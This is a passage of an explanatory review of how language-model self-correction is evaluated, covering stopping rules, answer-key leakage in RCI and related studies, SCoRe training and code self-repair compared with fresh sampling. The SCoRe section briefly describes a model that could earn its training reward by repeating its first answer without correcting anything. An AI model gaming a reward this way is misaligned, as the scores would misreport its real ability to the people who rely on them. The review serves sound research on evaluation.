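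A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a sequence of confidence intervals that is valid at all times at once. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one sample size fixed in advance. The tester can therefore stop at any point and the confidence sequence remains valid. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confidence sequences for evaluators who want to stop querying a model once its score is precise enough.

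*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to several rounds of self-improvement, in which a program proposes new versions of itself and keeps one only if it scores better. The method divides a single error allowance among the rounds to keep the risk of any wrong decision in the series below the chosen level. In six recorded series in which a model rewrote its own instructions, the method made no wrong decisions and needed 19.4% of the possible scores on average.

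None of this removes the inflation that comes from stopping each task at its first success. When the key keeps right answers from being changed, there are no breaks, so the gambler who bets on fixes never loses, and eight fixes are enough to turn one unit into more than 25. It is then statistically valid to conclude that the score rose, but with the key, blind retries would have raised it too. More data doesn't remove this inflation either, although it does shrink the gain from picking the best of five rounds, from 3.8 points with 200 questions to about 0.4 with 20,000. The model with a 20% chance of success per attempt still scores 67% under the stop-on-success rule, however many questions there are, and a confidence sequence would close in on 67%.

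### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesian statisticians think the reason for stopping should not affect the conclusion. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and use the data to update it to a posterior. Shaw (2022), in *Statistical Inference Lecture Two*, states their position as the stopping rule principle, under which the evidence from a sequential experiment does not depend on the stopping rule. Shaw reports that the principle has been attributed to the statistician George Barnard, and Berger, Wolpert and colleagues (1988) discuss the principle at length in *The Likelihood Principle*.

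If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, the probability that it fails four times and then succeeds is (1 - p)⁴p. This is the same whether the experimenters planned exactly five attempts or planned to stop at the first success, so the posterior for p is the same too. If all values of p are equally likely under the prior, the posterior mean is 2/7, or about 29%.

Insisting on unbiased estimates, by contrast, can give odd results. If a model fails four times and then succeeds, the unbiased estimate of its success rate is 1/5 if the experimenters planned five attempts, but zero if they planned to stop at the first success. The estimate is zero in the second case because the first attempt failed, even though the model later succeeded. Bayesians can fairly object that the same five results shouldn't lead to such different estimates because of what the experimenters intended.

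The principle is more controversial when the experimenter is looking for a significant result. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) quotes Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who argued in 1962 that it applies even if the experimenter stops on a criterion "sure to be satisfied sooner or later". Frequentists judge a method by how often it goes wrong over many repetitions, so they object to that certainty. *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) argues that the real significance level is the chance of a nominally significant result at any look at the data up to the point where the trial stops.

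Some statisticians who work with Bayesian methods also have reservations about how well these methods handle optional stopping. In *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) distinguish three things people mean when they say that Bayesian methods can handle it: the posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, the stated probabilities match how often hypotheses turn out true, or the rate of false alarms stays under control. They conclude that whether the methods work well in practice depends on the model, the prior and the purpose of the analysis. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) holds that full protection requires a prior that represents the analyst's beliefs at least fairly well, but many analysts use a default prior for convenience.

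Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, applies the Bayesian approach to language model testing with software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops collecting answers when the posterior interval for a score is narrow enough. In nine tests of about 200 questions with ten repeats each, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials with little change in the scores. In a separate simulation, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true value only about 80% of the time, so the stated probabilities may be too high. Because the software stops based on precision rather than success, a correct answer doesn't by itself end the questioning.

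The stopping rule principle applies to the full sequence of results, so it doesn't justify a stop-on-success score. With 1,000 tasks, p = 0.20 and up to five attempts per task, the full record has about 672 successes and 2,689 failures, and the posterior for p is concentrated near 20%. If the experimenters publish only that 672 of 1,000 last answers were right, they leave out most of the failures, and a Bayesian who treated those answers as 1,000 single attempts would put p near 67%. To analyse the shortened record correctly, the analyst must know the stopping rule, including the limit of five attempts per task.

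An analyst could instead calculate a posterior for the chance of success within five attempts. It would be centred on 67%, and it would be a valid estimate of how often this model finds a right answer when someone with the answer key checks up to five attempts. The attempts in this example are blind, so none of that success comes from self-correction.

A user without a key also needs to know the break rate, meaning how often the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. A test that protects right answers gives no data on this rate, so the posterior for the rate is the same as the prior. For the earlier model that scored 74.5% with the key, unaided accuracy after one round could be anywhere from 4.5%, if it broke every right answer, to 74.5%, if it broke none.

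## How much of the reported gain survives without the answer key?

In 2023, two groups reran correction loops without the answer key, and nearly every gain they examined turned into a loss. The models they tested are now long out of date. Since then, researchers have trained models to correct themselves and have found kinds of task where unaided correction works, so the results are now more mixed.

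### RCI with and without the key

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) introduced RCI, in which a model "Recursively Criticizes and Improves" its output. Huang and colleagues used prompts from this method on the yogurt problem. Kim and colleagues tested RCI with GPT-3.5 on eight question sets, at temperature 0 and with at most two rounds of correction. They ended the loop as soon as the output matched the stored answer. An appendix gives the scores when the stored answer was not used to decide when to stop.

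| Question set | First answer | RCI with the key | RCI without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.95% | 85.43% | 72.83% |
| MultiArith | 94.48% | 97.64% | 86.61% |
| AddSub | 88.58% | 89.76% | 83.07% |
| SVAMP | 80.70% | 84.65% | 79.13% |
| SingleEq | 86.61% | 94.49% | 83.07% |
| AQuA | 60.23% | 67.32% | 59.84% |
| CommonSenseQA | 64.56% | 68.11% | 46.06% |
| StrategyQA | 48.81% | 61.81% | 48.81% |

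With the key, all eight scores rise, by 5.9 points on average. Without it, seven fall and StrategyQA stays where it was, for an average loss of 5.3 points. (The appendix lists a first score of 48.42% for StrategyQA, which would make that a gain of 0.4 points.)

Because the model ran at temperature 0, it should have written almost the same text in both tests until the key ended the loop. So if the unaided runs also lasted two rounds, the gap between the last two columns is the share of questions that the model answered correctly at some stage but finished with a wrong answer, about 13% on GSM8K and 22% on CommonSenseQA.

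The largest gain, 13 points on StrategyQA, is also the least impressive. The questions are yes-or-no, so tossing a coin after each wrong answer would have raised the score to about 87% in two rounds. The model reached 61.81%, which suggests that it mostly kept its wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues disclosed that without the key the critic tends to condemn right answers, which lowers performance, and they described the correct label as a source of feedback. But they also wrote that unaided RCI matched the first answers on half of the eight question sets, when only three of its scores are within two points of the first answers' scores. In the caption of the main table, they wrote that RCI increases reasoning capability on all eight sets, which would mislead a reader who stopped there.

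In the paper's main experiments, an agent operated web pages without using the answer key in this way. It critiqued its plan once and rewrote an action only until the action had a valid format, which software can check without the right answer.

### The same models, tested both ways

Huang and colleagues chose three question sets on which earlier papers had reported large gains with the key. They first reproduced those gains with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and then repeated the experiment with the models themselves deciding whether to keep an answer. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K questions and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, while GPT-4 answered random samples of 200 from each. HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, contributed 100 questions. The scores after up to two rounds were:

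| Model and question set | First answer | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

None of the six gains survives without the answer key. Some of the losses are small enough to be chance, but GPT-4's drop from 191 right answers to 178 on GSM8K probably isn't. Even if GPT-4 corrected all nine of its wrong answers, it must have changed 22 right answers to wrong ones, and an imbalance that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

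GPT-3.5's results on CommonSenseQA are the most extreme. On the same questions, it gains 14 points with the answer key and loses 34 without it. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to the wrong options, which usually have some connection to the question, so a model told that its answer has problems can easily find a reason to prefer another. GSM8K questions don't come with answer options, and GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on them about three quarters of the time.

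They also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature 0, with three review prompts that did not presuppose a mistake. Llama-2 did badly with all three, falling from 62.0% on GSM8K to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo lost much less with its best prompt, which asked it to verify the answer and explain. It fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA, a loss of one answer out of 200 on each. For the strongest model and prompt, then, the evidence shows neither a gain nor harm.

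### Two other ways to manufacture a gain

Removing the answer key is not enough to make a comparison fair. Huang and colleagues found two other problems in published work that can produce a gain even when the model isn't told whether its answers are right.

One problem is comparing methods that use unequal numbers of responses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The method's inventors tested it on 100 GSM8K questions and reported that it improved reasoning compared with a vote among three answers. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the full test set, with three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate, and compared debate with self-consistency at equal numbers of responses.

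| Responses per question | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate improves on the 76.7% scored by a single answer, but with nine responses it scores 5.2 points lower than a simple vote among the same number. The second round of debate added nothing, while adding three more responses to the vote raised its score by 2.9 points. Huang and colleagues therefore see debate as another way to reach a consensus among several samples, but a less effective one than voting.

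A weak first prompt can also inflate the measured gain. Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly critiques and rewrites its own output, reported an increase from 44.0% to 67.0% in the share of concepts covered on a task that requires writing text with 20 to 30 given concepts. However, the first prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include all of them, and the model got that instruction only from the feedback prompt.

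With the original first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the concepts at first and 61.1% after correction, which took seven calls. Huang and colleagues added one sentence to that prompt, asking for a paragraph that included all the concepts, and the model covered 81.8% in a single call. When they applied Self-Refine's correction prompts to these better drafts, coverage fell to 75.1%. Correction improved the original drafts, but the gain came from telling the model what the task was.

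### Which experiments can answer which question?

Kamoi and colleagues based a classification on these objections. They first exclude from the evidence on self-correction the experiments they call unrealistic, such as those that rely on the correct answers.

They then divide the realistic methods by the quality of the first answer. A fair test starts from the best answer the system can give with the information and tools available to it. An unfair test withholds some of that information or some of those tools until the correction stage. For example, a system that answers from memory and then checks its answer with a search engine will probably improve, but it could have searched before answering. Running a program to find its errors is fair, because the system has to write the program before it can run it.

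An unfair test can still show that a system's final output is better than a rival method's, which is enough for someone choosing a product, but it can't show that the model improved on the best first response it could have given.

RCI's reasoning experiments fall into the unrealistic class because they used the answer key to decide when to stop. So does one experiment with Reflexion, an agent method, because it told the model whether its answer matched the key. Self-Refine is realistic but unfair. Kamoi and colleagues found that, besides vague instructions, some of its first prompts contained worked examples with wrong labels, while the correction prompts had the right ones. They also count work on removing harmful content as unfair when the first prompt didn't ask the model to avoid such content.

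After these exclusions, they found no major study published by May 2024 in which prompting alone got a model to correct itself successfully in general tasks. They found two exceptions, which later evidence has mostly supported. Correction can work on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, and large-scale training can teach a model to correct itself.

### Was the prompt to blame?

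The survey's checklist also covers negative results. Anyone who reports that models cannot correct themselves should have given them good prompts for doing so. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that the experiments with GPT-3.5 failed this standard because the prompt told the model to find problems and the temperature was 1.

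A question about where to find a snake in tall grass illustrates the first point. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it noted that snakes also live in other places and switched to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when asked instead whether its answer was the most appropriate one.

Their argument about temperature concerns the moment when the model judges its own answer. Suppose it would accept the answer with probability α at temperature 1. At temperature T, the probability becomes

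α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 - α)^(1/T)).

If α is 0.7 for a right answer, the model rejects that answer 30% of the time at temperature 1, about 16% of the time at 0.5, and never as the temperature approaches 0. A model that leans towards the right verdict is therefore most accurate when its choice has no randomness. Without randomness, though, a model that leans towards rejecting right answers rejects them every time.

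With a neutral prompt and temperature 0, the collapse on CommonSenseQA disappeared. GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 76.00% when it gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49% when it gave its reasons first. On 1,221 questions, those gains amount to one and seven more correct answers. When the first prompt did not ask for reasoning, a review with reasons first raised the score from 75.35% to 75.92%. The model got the same score by reasoning in its first answer, so this is a small example of a gain that comes from a weak first prompt.

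Liu and colleagues are right that the 34-point loss is due more to one prompt than to the model. The prompt seems to matter more than the temperature, because RCI lost 18.5 points on the same kind of question at temperature 0. But Liu and colleagues also found very little self-correction, and Llama-2 still lost accuracy with a neutral prompt at temperature 0.

Zhang recently tested the effect of wording on a larger scale, with five review prompts and eleven models on BoolQ. Average accuracy fell with all five prompts, but least with the neutral one. When prompts pushed harder for a change of answer, models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

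### Training a model to correct itself

If the problem is that models can't tell when to leave an answer alone, training might teach them. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with SCoRe, a method from Google DeepMind. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. SCoRe uses the answer key to calculate the rewards during training. At test time, the model revises every answer once, without being told whether it was right.

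Simpler kinds of training had not worked well. After training on its own successful corrections, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 14.2 points lower on its second answers to problems from the MATH collection than on its first. Adding examples in which both answers were right turned this into a gain of 0.4 points, mainly because the model learned to change almost nothing. Training on a fixed set of mistakes made a model better at fixing those mistakes, but not the new ones it made after training.

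Plain reinforcement learning also has an easy way out. A model can earn the full reward by giving the best answer it can at once and then repeating it, which involves no correction. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards good second answers while holding the first answers close to those of the original model, so that the model has to learn to improve on them. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

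bonus = α × (score of the second answer - score of the first),

where a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and α is a positive number. Fixing a wrong answer earns 1 + α, keeping a right one earns 1, staying wrong earns nothing, and breaking a right answer costs α.

On 500 MATH problems, the results with a single unaided revision were:

| Model | First answer | Second answer | Fixed (share of all problems) | Broken (share of all problems) |
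|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The same model after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The reported 15.6% improvement in self-correction is the difference between a loss of 11.2 points before training and a gain of 4.4 points after it. A user of the trained model sees only the 4.4-point gain. Most of the change came from the model breaking fewer right answers. The share of right answers it changed to wrong ones fell from 30% to 2.3%, while the share of wrong answers it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

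These figures also show that testing with the answer key can hide a large difference between models. If the key had kept right answers from being changed, the original model would have gained 4.6 points and the trained one 5.8. Those gains are similar, even though the original model changes nearly a third of its right answers to wrong ones and the trained model changes hardly any.

On the HumanEval programming problems, another Gemini model trained with SCoRe scored 52.4% on its first answers and 64.6% on its second. Before this training, it scored 53.7% and 56.7%. The model had no access to the scoring tests in either case.

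The gain on MATH is smaller against a stronger baseline. The team also trained a version of the model to give a single good answer, and it scored 61.8% on its first attempt. SCoRe's second answer is 2.6 points more accurate but requires an extra response. When both methods used 32 responses per problem, voting among independent answers improved accuracy by 7.4 points, while drawing 16 answers, revising each once and then voting improved it by 10.5. This is some of the best evidence that a trained model's revisions can improve accuracy more than fresh attempts.

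### When checking is easier than answering

The other exception needs no special training. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models from four companies without an answer key, on tasks that differ in how easily a model can check its work. The clearest results come from the SAT problems mentioned earlier. A problem with 20 variables has about a million possible combinations of true and false, but checking a proposed solution only requires reading through the formula once.

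All five models improved on SAT. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 60.7% to 82.9%, and DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%. On average, the review removed about two thirds of the errors. The study did not compare the review with a fresh attempt, but a fresh attempt would have replaced about as many correct answers with wrong ones as it fixed. DeepSeek V3.1's review, by contrast, fixed its answers to 14.5% of the problems and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 0.4%. The models must have been able to recognise many of their correct solutions.

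Results look very different on the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which require expert knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11.0% right at first and 13.5% after its review, but only 2.5% right both times. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, about 1.5% would be right both times. The model changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about as many wrong ones. DeepSeek V3.1 improved more, from 13.5% to 20.0%, which was statistically significant, but it also changed most of its right answers to wrong ones.

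The same pattern appears across the tasks in BBEH. Two other language models rated how easy it was to verify an answer in each task, and tasks with easier verification tended to have larger average gains from review (rank correlation 0.65). So did tasks that needed more reasoning (0.54). Film recommendations are hard to verify and need little reasoning, and review tended to improve them little or not at all. An extreme case is Codenames, a word game with no clearly right move, where Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse as a result.

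Kamoi and colleagues anticipated this kind of result but interpret it cautiously. They say that a model that can easily verify an answer is in the same position as one with a strong outside tool or the answer key. That seems a little harsh, because in SAT the model does the checking itself, and a user without the key still benefits. But success on SAT gives little reason to expect success on questions where the model has nothing to check its answer against.

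### What one bit from an oracle adds

Tao and colleagues also had human annotators answer the questions twice, showing them their first answers the second time. On the four-option mathematics test, the annotators' average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while the models' accuracy hardly changed.

When the oracle told the models only whether their first answer was right, all five scored higher than in unaided review, by between 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 for GPT-4o. Much of the weaker models' gain came from keeping right answers. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, gained 5.9 points, but its corrections added only about 3.8. At least two points must therefore come from right answers that it would otherwise have abandoned.

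Models did worse still when rating how positive a film review was on a scale from 1 to 10. Unaided revision increased the squared error of all five models by 5% to 29%. The model was instructed to agree or disagree with the earlier rating, which may have encouraged needless changes. A more neutral prompt reduced the increase in error but did not eliminate it.

Tao and colleagues argue that any model rereading its own answer receives no new information about the truth, so the second pass can't reduce its uncertainty. They conclude that such reflection amounts to generating another answer under the influence of the first. This argument would be decisive if the model had already drawn every conclusion from the question, but real models haven't, and a second pass gives them more computation. Checking a proposed SAT solution clearly helps, for example, even though the solution contains no information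 that wasn't already in the formula.

Their own data also contain a small exception to their claim that reflection never produced a statistically significant improvement over answering afresh. On TISER, a test of reasoning about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 54.8% with reflection and 53.0% with fresh answers over ten runs of each, a statistically significant difference.

### Models that check their work before answering

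Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer and often question their own steps, which leaves less for a separate round of review to correct. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this kind of correction by planting errors in half-finished solutions and letting the models continue. All the models sometimes repaired the error, including ones whose makers had not advertised any training for it, but only DeepSeek-R1's accuracy did not drop appreciably. However, a model may find it easier to spot a planted error than a mistake that follows from its own misunderstanding.

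Results for an extra round are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) concludes that DeepSeek-R1 improves consistently with repeated refinement, but in tests by Tao and colleagues it gained almost nothing on mathematics and lost slightly on TISER. Two newer models in the same tests declined slightly on mathematics, GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, versions of Gemini Pro improved on every task, but by less than 1.5 points except on SAT and the word games. These small changes fit Liu and Meng's earlier finding that o3-mini gained from repeated correction while GPT-5 lost.

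Zhang's study covers more models than any of these, including some trained for reasoning. Unaided revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Most models did not lose accuracy on GSM8K or Corr2Cause, and some improved. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 87.2% to 90.3% on GSM8K.

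The biggest gains in that study are somewhat suspect because several start from strangely low scores. Llama-3.1-8B began at 17.4% on GSM8K, while an older Llama model of the same size began at 71.0% in Yang and colleagues' tests. The first prompt or its length limit probably lowered the newer model's first score, and the second pass then made up for it. Reasoning models can have a similar problem. Zhang capped Phi-4-reasoning-plus at 1,024 reasoning tokens, and about half of its first attempts on GSM8K hit the cap before the model had finished reasoning. The second pass therefore partly served as extra reasoning time. Even so, the model corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 correct answers to wrong ones.

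*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares one method with and without the answer key. The model writes a solution one step at a time. If a check finds the answer wrong, the model identifies the first faulty step, goes back to the step before it and continues from there. The comparison covers eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, including OpenAI's open reasoning models, on six sets of mathematics, science and everyday reasoning questions.

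The reported improvements of 15% to 31% relied on an oracle to identify wrong answers. They include the benefit of repeated attempts, but the step-by-step structure also mattered. With the same oracle, the procedure corrected 34% more wrong solutions when applied to step-by-step reasoning than when applied to ordinary continuous reasoning. Continuing from a point before the first error was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as continuing from a point after it.

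When the models had to check their own answers, they fixed 10.8% of the wrong ones and broke 3.9% of the right ones. At those average rates, self-correction helps a model that starts below about 73% accuracy and harms one that starts above it, by the rule that c/e must exceed a/(1 - a). The checking also got worse in later rounds, as the models rejected a growing share of right answers. This is partly a selection effect, because a right answer leaves the loop once the model accepts it, so the right answers that remain are ones the model has already rejected.

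Samanta and colleagues got better results by having the model answer separate questions about its facts and calculations without seeing its solution, and by passing its findings on to the later steps. This nearly doubled the improvement for OpenAI's open models, which checked most reliably. For all the models with at least 14 billion parameters, the method matched or beat two established methods that rewrite the whole answer. Those two methods produced almost no improvement on Llama-70B and Qwen-32B.

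## Does repairing failed code beat writing a fresh program?

In self-repair, a language model writes a program, software runs the tests, and after a failure the model sees its program and the error message and tries again, much as a programmer would. Many coding agents work like this. Code seems a good place to look for useful correction, because tests give real information about a failure and users sometimes have them, though whether the model may see the same tests that decide its score is a separate question. But every repair is also another attempt, which the model could have used to write a new program.

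### Counting the programs in a repair tree

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made the first careful comparison of the two at equal budgets. They describe self-repair as a tree. The task description is the root, and several independent first drafts grow from it. If none of the drafts passes, the model explains what is wrong with each one and writes repaired versions. With d first drafts and r repairs of each, the tree contains up to

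d + d × r

programs. Olausson and colleagues compared the tree's chance of containing a passing program with pass@k for the same number of independent programs. Ten drafts with one repair each count as 20 programs, and two drafts with ten repairs each count as 22.

On 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of interview and contest problems, GPT-4 solved 1.05 times as many tasks with ten drafts and one repair each as it did with 20 fresh programs. With two drafts and ten repairs each, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh programs. The best split between drafts and repairs solved 8% more tasks than the same number of fresh programs. GPT-3.5 gained only marginally from repair on APPS overall, but its relative gain reached 34% on the hardest problems.

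The split between drafts and repairs matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose a fresh program passes 20% of the time. One failed draft in five contains a slip that the model always fixes, and the others use a wrong approach that it never fixes, so repairs also succeed 20% of the time on average. Ten drafts with one repair each then solve the task 98.8% of the time, the same as 20 fresh programs. Two drafts with ten repairs each solve it only 59% of the time, compared with 99.3% for 22 fresh programs, because all 20 repairs fail when both drafts use a wrong approach.

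Real drafts don't fall into such clear groups, and the penalty on APPS was much smaller. But extra first drafts still helped consistently, while extra repairs of the same drafts added little. Olausson and colleagues also found it hard to predict when repair would work better. On easier tasks, a model succeeds more often at repairing its programs, but a fresh program is also more likely to pass.

Counting programs ignores the tokens used for explanations, but when Olausson and colleagues counted tokens instead, the overall trends stayed the same. Counting a whole conversation as one attempt can distort the result much more, because repair then gets several programs per attempt. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) therefore fixes the total number of programs.

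### A placebo for program repair

Verma's study, in which a small model's 12.2-point gain from feedback turned into a loss against blind resampling, was designed to find out which part of the feedback matters. After a failure, the model got one of four prompts:

- the original task and nothing else (blind resampling)
- the task, the failed program and a bare notice that it was wrong (placebo feedback)
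- the task, the failed program and the test output, with the failing input and the expected and actual results
- the same test output, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program (reflection)

Verma used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code-writing models from Alibaba, on the 378 Python tasks of MBPP+, with up to eight retries per task.

| Parameters | First attempt | Blind resampling | Placebo | Test output | Reflection |
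|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

All four conditions started from the same failed programs, so Verma could compare them task by task. McNemar's test, which suits such paired results, uses only the tasks on which two conditions differ and tests whether one condition wins more of them than chance would explain. For the smallest model, the 6.1-point loss to blind resampling amounts to 23 tasks, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. At 7 billion parameters, blind resampling and the best condition did not differ significantly.

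More surprisingly, showing the model the failing input and the expected result added nothing over the placebo for the smallest model, 2.6 points for the middle one and 0.8 for the largest, and none of these differences is statistically significant. With 378 tasks, the study could have missed a benefit of two or three points, but it would have detected a large one. Reflection used the most output tokens. For the largest model, it used 2.5 times as many as blind resampling, for a gain of 0.8 points that could easily be chance.

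### Why the failed program gets in the way

Verma attributes the losses to anchoring, meaning that a model shown its failed program tends to make small edits instead of looking for a different approach. Verma scored how similar each program's text was to the previous attempt, from 0 to 1. Showing the model its own program raised the average similarity by 0.30 to 0.38. Between 33% and 68% of those retries were nearly identical to the program that had just failed (a similarity above 0.95), compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. A near copy of a failed program will usually fail again, so eight anchored retries give the model fewer real chances to succeed than eight blind ones.

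To test whether longer prompts could have caused the same losses by distracting a small model, Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt. This made no measurable difference. The smallest model lost almost the same amount, 6.3 points, with uncompressed weights, which suggests that compressing the weights to fit a home computer did not cause the losses either. The 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, a model from a different developer, lost 11.4 points when given test output. The 6.7-billion-parameter version lost 2.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

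According to Verma, anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is better, because a good draft is worth staying close to. Across six set-ups, the placebo's loss to blind resampling shrank steadily as first-attempt accuracy rose, with a correlation of 0.96. Part of this is because a model that fails fewer tasks at first has fewer on which the placebo can fall behind. As a share of the tasks each model failed at first, the loss is between 14% and 18% in the four weakest set-ups, 11% for the larger DeepSeek model and 7% for the largest Qwen model. The loss therefore still declines in the two strongest set-ups after adjusting for the number of failed tasks, but there is little sign of a decline among the four weakest.

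Aphale and Singh (2026) report a much larger penalty for editing in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. After 252 failures, it got short guidance matched to the failure, such as a reminder to grasp an object before lifting it. With this guidance, the model recovered from 85.3% of the failures within five retries when it wrote a fresh program, but from 21.4% when it also saw the failed program and had to edit it. The wording of the instruction also changed, so Aphale and Singh do not conclude what caused the difference.

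The temperature setting can distort the comparison between feedback and blind retries. Verma ran every retry at temperature 0.8, after noticing in preparation that greedy decoding returned exactly the same program each time, which makes eight blind retries worth no more than one. Feedback changes the prompt, so the model can produce a different program even with greedy decoding. A test with greedy retries could therefore make almost any feedback look useful.

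### A better result for larger models

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* reports more favorable results for repair. It tested four models on the 164 HumanEval problems, comparing up to four repairs of a failed program with five independently written programs.

| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with fresh programs | Tokens with repair | Tokens with fresh programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
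| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Repair does worse than writing a fresh program only for the weakest model, which fits Verma's finding that the penalty for repairing shrinks as models improve. The study concludes that error messages become more valuable than the variety of fresh attempts once a model can interpret them.

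However, the study notes that its comparison mixes the effect of the error messages with that of temperature, which was 0 for repair and 0.8 for fresh programs. This difference could favour either method, because temperature 0 may give a better first program but 0.8 gives more variety over five attempts. Separating the two effects would require running repair at 0.8 as well.

The gaps are also small. Llama 3.3 70B's advantage is four problems and Scout's is six. In another experiment in the same study, Llama 3.3 70B's first-attempt score varied between 81.1% and 84.1% across sessions, even at temperature 0.

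The token saving comes from an unequal comparison. Repair stopped at the first success, so Llama 3.3 70B wrote only 236 programs for the 164 problems, while the test of fresh programs apparently drew all five samples for every problem, 820 in total. Repair used more tokens per program, about 475 against 280, probably because each repair prompt contains the old program and the error. If the fresh attempts had also stopped at the first success, they would have used around 70,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for repair.

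Qwen3 32B did considerably better when the repair prompt asked it to reason about the error step by step, solving 97.0% of the problems after two repairs. But the prompt for first attempts told the models to return code without explanations, so they had less room to reason when writing a fresh program than when repairing one. Some of the gain may therefore come from thinking longer rather than from reading the error.

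### Stronger models and trained repairers

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used one set of tests for feedback and a separate, private set for scoring. Each model had three attempts per problem on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks. GPT-4o solved 25.3% of the problems with independent programs and 24.3% when it saw test output between attempts. Llama 3.1 70B solved 26.2% with independent programs and 27.4% with test output. The Llama model often returned the same program even when the feedback showed an error, so anchoring is not limited to very small models.

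They then trained the Llama model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its last program passed all the tests. Afterwards, it solved 30.3% with independent programs and 40.1% with feedback. To check that the model was using the feedback, they replaced it with test output from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem, and the model repaired far fewer of its errors. They ran these comparisons at temperature 0.2, where fresh programs vary little, which favours repair. But at temperature 1.0 the trained model still did better with several rounds of feedback than with the same number of independent programs. Results for untrained models may therefore be weak evidence about newer models whose developers trained them to work through failing tests.

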